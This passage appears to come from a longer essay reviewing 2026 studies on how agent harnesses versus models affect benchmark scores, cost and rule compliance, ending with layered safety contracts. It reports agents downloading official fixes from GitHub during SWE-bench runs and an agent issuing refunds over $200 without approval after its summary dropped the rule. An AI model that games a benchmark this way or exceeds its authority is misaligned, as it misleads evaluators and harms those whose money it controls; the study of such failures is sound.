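The strongest claim for the harness comes from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. For long tasks and models of similar ability, they argue, changing the harness often moves the score at least as much as changing the model. They collected published comparisons in which the model stayed the same:

| Model | Benchmark | Harness change | Score (%) |
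|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | Standard harness to Claude Code | 45.9 to 55.4 |
| Grok 4 | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent to xAI's own | 58.6 to 72–75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | HAL Generalist to SWE-agent | 34 to 68 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | SWE-bench Verified Mini | HAL Generalist to SWE-agent | 12 to 46 |

All four models date from 2025. Different teams built these harnesses with different budgets, so the gaps don't show which feature made the difference.

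Zhang and colleagues also built three harnesses and ran a controlled test of each with GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 software bugs, with two runs per combination of harness and model. The barest harness had no retries and no context compression, while the fullest checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Moving from the barest to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points. With the same harness, the models' scores differed by at most 5 points. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

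That ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses were tested. The models ranked close together on a leaderboard, while the harnesses ranged from minimal to elaborate. Three similar harnesses and three very different models could have produced the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that 7.8 is universal. They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons, but some of the gaps were only half a percentage point, which is one outcome in 200 attempts.

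### A harness swap next to a plain rerun

An agent's results vary between runs of the same setup, so a test that swaps one layer needs a control. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reruns the same model in the same harness as its control. It tests seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, and counts how many tasks change from pass to fail or the reverse.

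| Change between two runs | Median share of the 45 hardest tasks with a different outcome |
|---|---|
| None (a rerun) | 13% |
| Harness | 13% |
| Model | 26% |

The agents also edited nearly the same files after a harness swap as after a rerun. On a larger set of easier tasks, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, even though Claude Code puts 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions before every step and mini-SWE-agent puts 800.

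Without the reruns, Liu and Han could have reported an unreliable effect. In their second run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

They did find large effects in particular pairings of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses. This is probably because some of the model's responses hit the length limit and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, didn't prompt it to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent.

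The harness often affected cost more than the number of tasks solved. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the same hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that changing the harness had a modest effect. Three models each attempted 36 long research and engineering tasks three times in Claude Code, OpenCode and the model's own harness. The models ranked in the same order in all three settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model's best-of-three score changed by at most 0.035. The largest rise in a model's average over three attempts was 0.055, when Kimi-K2.7-Code moved from Claude Code to its own harness. A better-matched harness seems to have made good runs more frequent without making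 the best runs much better.

### Do stronger models need less harness?

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode, across ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. When the Qwen models repaired reported bugs, OpenCode's lead shrank from 6 points with the weakest model to 2.67 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the weakest little and the middle ones more. With the strongest DeepSeek model, the two harnesses scored 34.3% and 33.7%.

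The pattern changed on two benchmarks that are more open-ended, in which agents build whole programs or do varied tasks with existing code. There, OpenCode mainly helped the stronger models. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use a complex harness. Bug repair follows a familiar routine, and developers may have trained recent models on it, so these models need less support there.

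They then added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and had two models build programs. With Qwen3.7-Max, file tools added 4.57 points and subagents designed for this task added 5.91. Context compression lowered the score by 4.86 points, and general-purpose subagents also lowered it. All the components together added 7.37 points, less than the sum of the two largest gains. But the full version also included the harmful components, so this result doesn't show how much the helpful ones interfered with each other.

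Huyut measured compliance instead of completion, running four open-weight models in five harnesses each on 156 cases in the simulated bank, under rules based largely on European law. The gap in compliance between a model's best and worst harness ranged from 1.9 to 11.5 points. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four models when another copy of it reviewed each action, and the least compliant when it could reach the rules only through a search tool.

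The test for an interaction between model and harness gave p = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the study by itself only suggests that the best harness depends on the model. That conclusion is more plausible given the much larger reversals in *SciWorkBench*, the pairings in Liu and Han's tests, and the AM-Bench runs, in which the same harness change helped one model and hurt another.

### Why the results disagree

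Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment changed. Zhang and colleagues compared a bare harness with a full one, while Liu and Han compared three finished products. A harness without retries may fail many tasks, but two harnesses that both handle errors well can be nearly interchangeable. The choice of models also affects whether rankings change, because a small harness effect can reverse the order of two models that are half a point apart, but not two that are far apart.

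Some published score gaps come from differences in the adapter, the code that connects a harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A reader who saw only the lower score might blame the harness's design.

Step limits can also favour one design. In Hu and colleagues' bug-repair tests with Qwen3.7-Max, OpenCode made an average of 72 tool calls in 37 steps, and mini-SWE-agent made 42 in 44 steps, so the same limit allows OpenCode more tool calls. Zhang and colleagues stopped every run after 50 steps, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent on Liu and Han's hard tasks. Under a tight limit, a fuller harness's advantage may come partly from finishing in fewer steps.

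Internet access can distort scores too. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked network access. With the network open, a comparison of harnesses might partly measure how easily each one lets a model find the answer.

Finally, many comparisons use too few tasks. Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks would reveal a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while 445 tasks would reveal a difference of about 5 points four times in five. In their own study, most differences between these three products, for a given model, were too small for a single run to establish, which does not mean that harnesses make no difference.

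### Will models absorb the harness?

Some developers expect better models to take over work that now needs special code. The shrinking gap in bug repair fits this expectation, as does Liu and Han's finding that Claude Opus 5 hardly needed some of Claude Code's features. When they removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its command line, or used a year-old release, the number of the 45 hardest tasks the model solved changed by at most one each time.

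Training inside a harness takes this further. OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, as its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. When an attempt at a task succeeds in training, the reward also reinforces the choices the model made in writing its summaries. The model can therefore learn to keep what it will need later, which a fixed summary prompt can't teach it.

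But the reward depends only on what the developer scores. If the developer scores only the finished program, a summary that omits "don't use the internet" doesn't lower the reward, and may even raise it. Training with compaction could therefore improve an agent's memory of its work more than its memory of its rules, unless the training also penalizes violations.

It can also make the parts harder to swap. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the base models varied far less. A builder may end up with a shorter harness and a model that works well only inside it.

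Zhang and colleagues reply that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved, and that a better model still needs feedback from software around it. The growing complexity is weak evidence of that need, because developers may add features for users, safety or competition without improving the score. In another study that Liu and Han cite, 35 successive releases of one harness brought no significant gain for a fixed model and nearly doubled its token use.

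The reply is much stronger for permissions and records, which have to stay outside the model however good it becomes. The pass-rate comparisons don't measure the value of either. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent had almost equal average scores, although only Claude Code has a permission system. A company that chose between them by score would overlook the difference that matters most for an agent with access to money.

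Huyut's results suggest that some work, such as counting days, should move out of the model and into ordinary code. A reviewer based on the same model as the agent reduced the share of cases with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4% without increasing wrongful refusals. But it did not help with the 14-day limit for cancelling a loan, where 66.7% of cases were correct with or without it, probably because the reviewer made the same date errors as the agent.

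### Contracts between layers

To separate the layers, designers need to specify what each layer can rely on from the others. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a contract for each layer. The contract states what the layer assumes, what it guarantees when that assumption holds, and the probability of the guarantee being met. One layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

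One design divides safety checks into three layers, according to when the necessary information becomes available. A user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the agent observes anything. An operational layer then checks whether the system is certified to act in the current conditions, and a functional layer monitors the action. For example, a care-home robot has to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. The user layer rejects a plan that leaves out the water. The operational layer blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way and sets a speed limit in a dim corridor. The functional layer has to keep the robot within that limit as it moves.

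The probabilities then combine by standard rules:

```
P(all three hold) = P(user)
                  × P(operational, given user)
                  × P(functional, given user and operational)

P(all three hold) ≥ P(user) + P(operational) + P(functional) − 2
```

The second line gives the worst case, in which no two layers fail in the same run, as in the earlier calculation for eight layers. If each guarantee holds with 99% probability, all three hold with at least 97% probability. At 60% each, the lower bound is negative and therefore useless.

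Bensalem and colleagues claim that no single layer can do all this. They are right that a check before the search can't establish what the search will return. But they accept that one component could rebuild the three stages internally, so their argument supports checks at three times more than it supports three separate programs. The case for separate programs depends on outside enforcement.

Certifying a layer is harder than applying the formulas, because its probability has to be estimated from observed runs. The harness comparisons show that a part can behave differently with another model, so a shop that replaced its model would have to measure the guarantees again. Bensalem and colleagues list related problems as unsolved: estimating probabilities from runs whose events depend on each other, keeping contracts valid as conditions change, and extending them to several agents. The user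 layer also depends on translating informal requests into checkable rules, which is a weak point in formal verification too.

Contracts can still be useful without certified probabilities, because writing them down exposes assumptions that nobody guarantees. The refund system had at least three:

| Layer | What it assumed | What the system actually provided | Orders affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The search returns every double-charged order | At most 50 rows, with no total | 10 |
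| Authority | The model asks before any refund over $200 | No such request after the summary dropped the rule | 4 |
| Execution | A repeated request doesn't pay twice | A new refund for every request | 1 |

If the shop had replaced only its model, the new one might have searched again after receiving exactly 50 rows, or kept the $200 rule in its summary. That could have saved up to 14 orders. No model could have prevented the second refund for order 1042, because the network library resent the request without calling the model. With any model, a $200 gate in the harness and a provider that honoured a fixed key for each refund would have prevented five of the bad results, as long as the manager answered the gate's requests.
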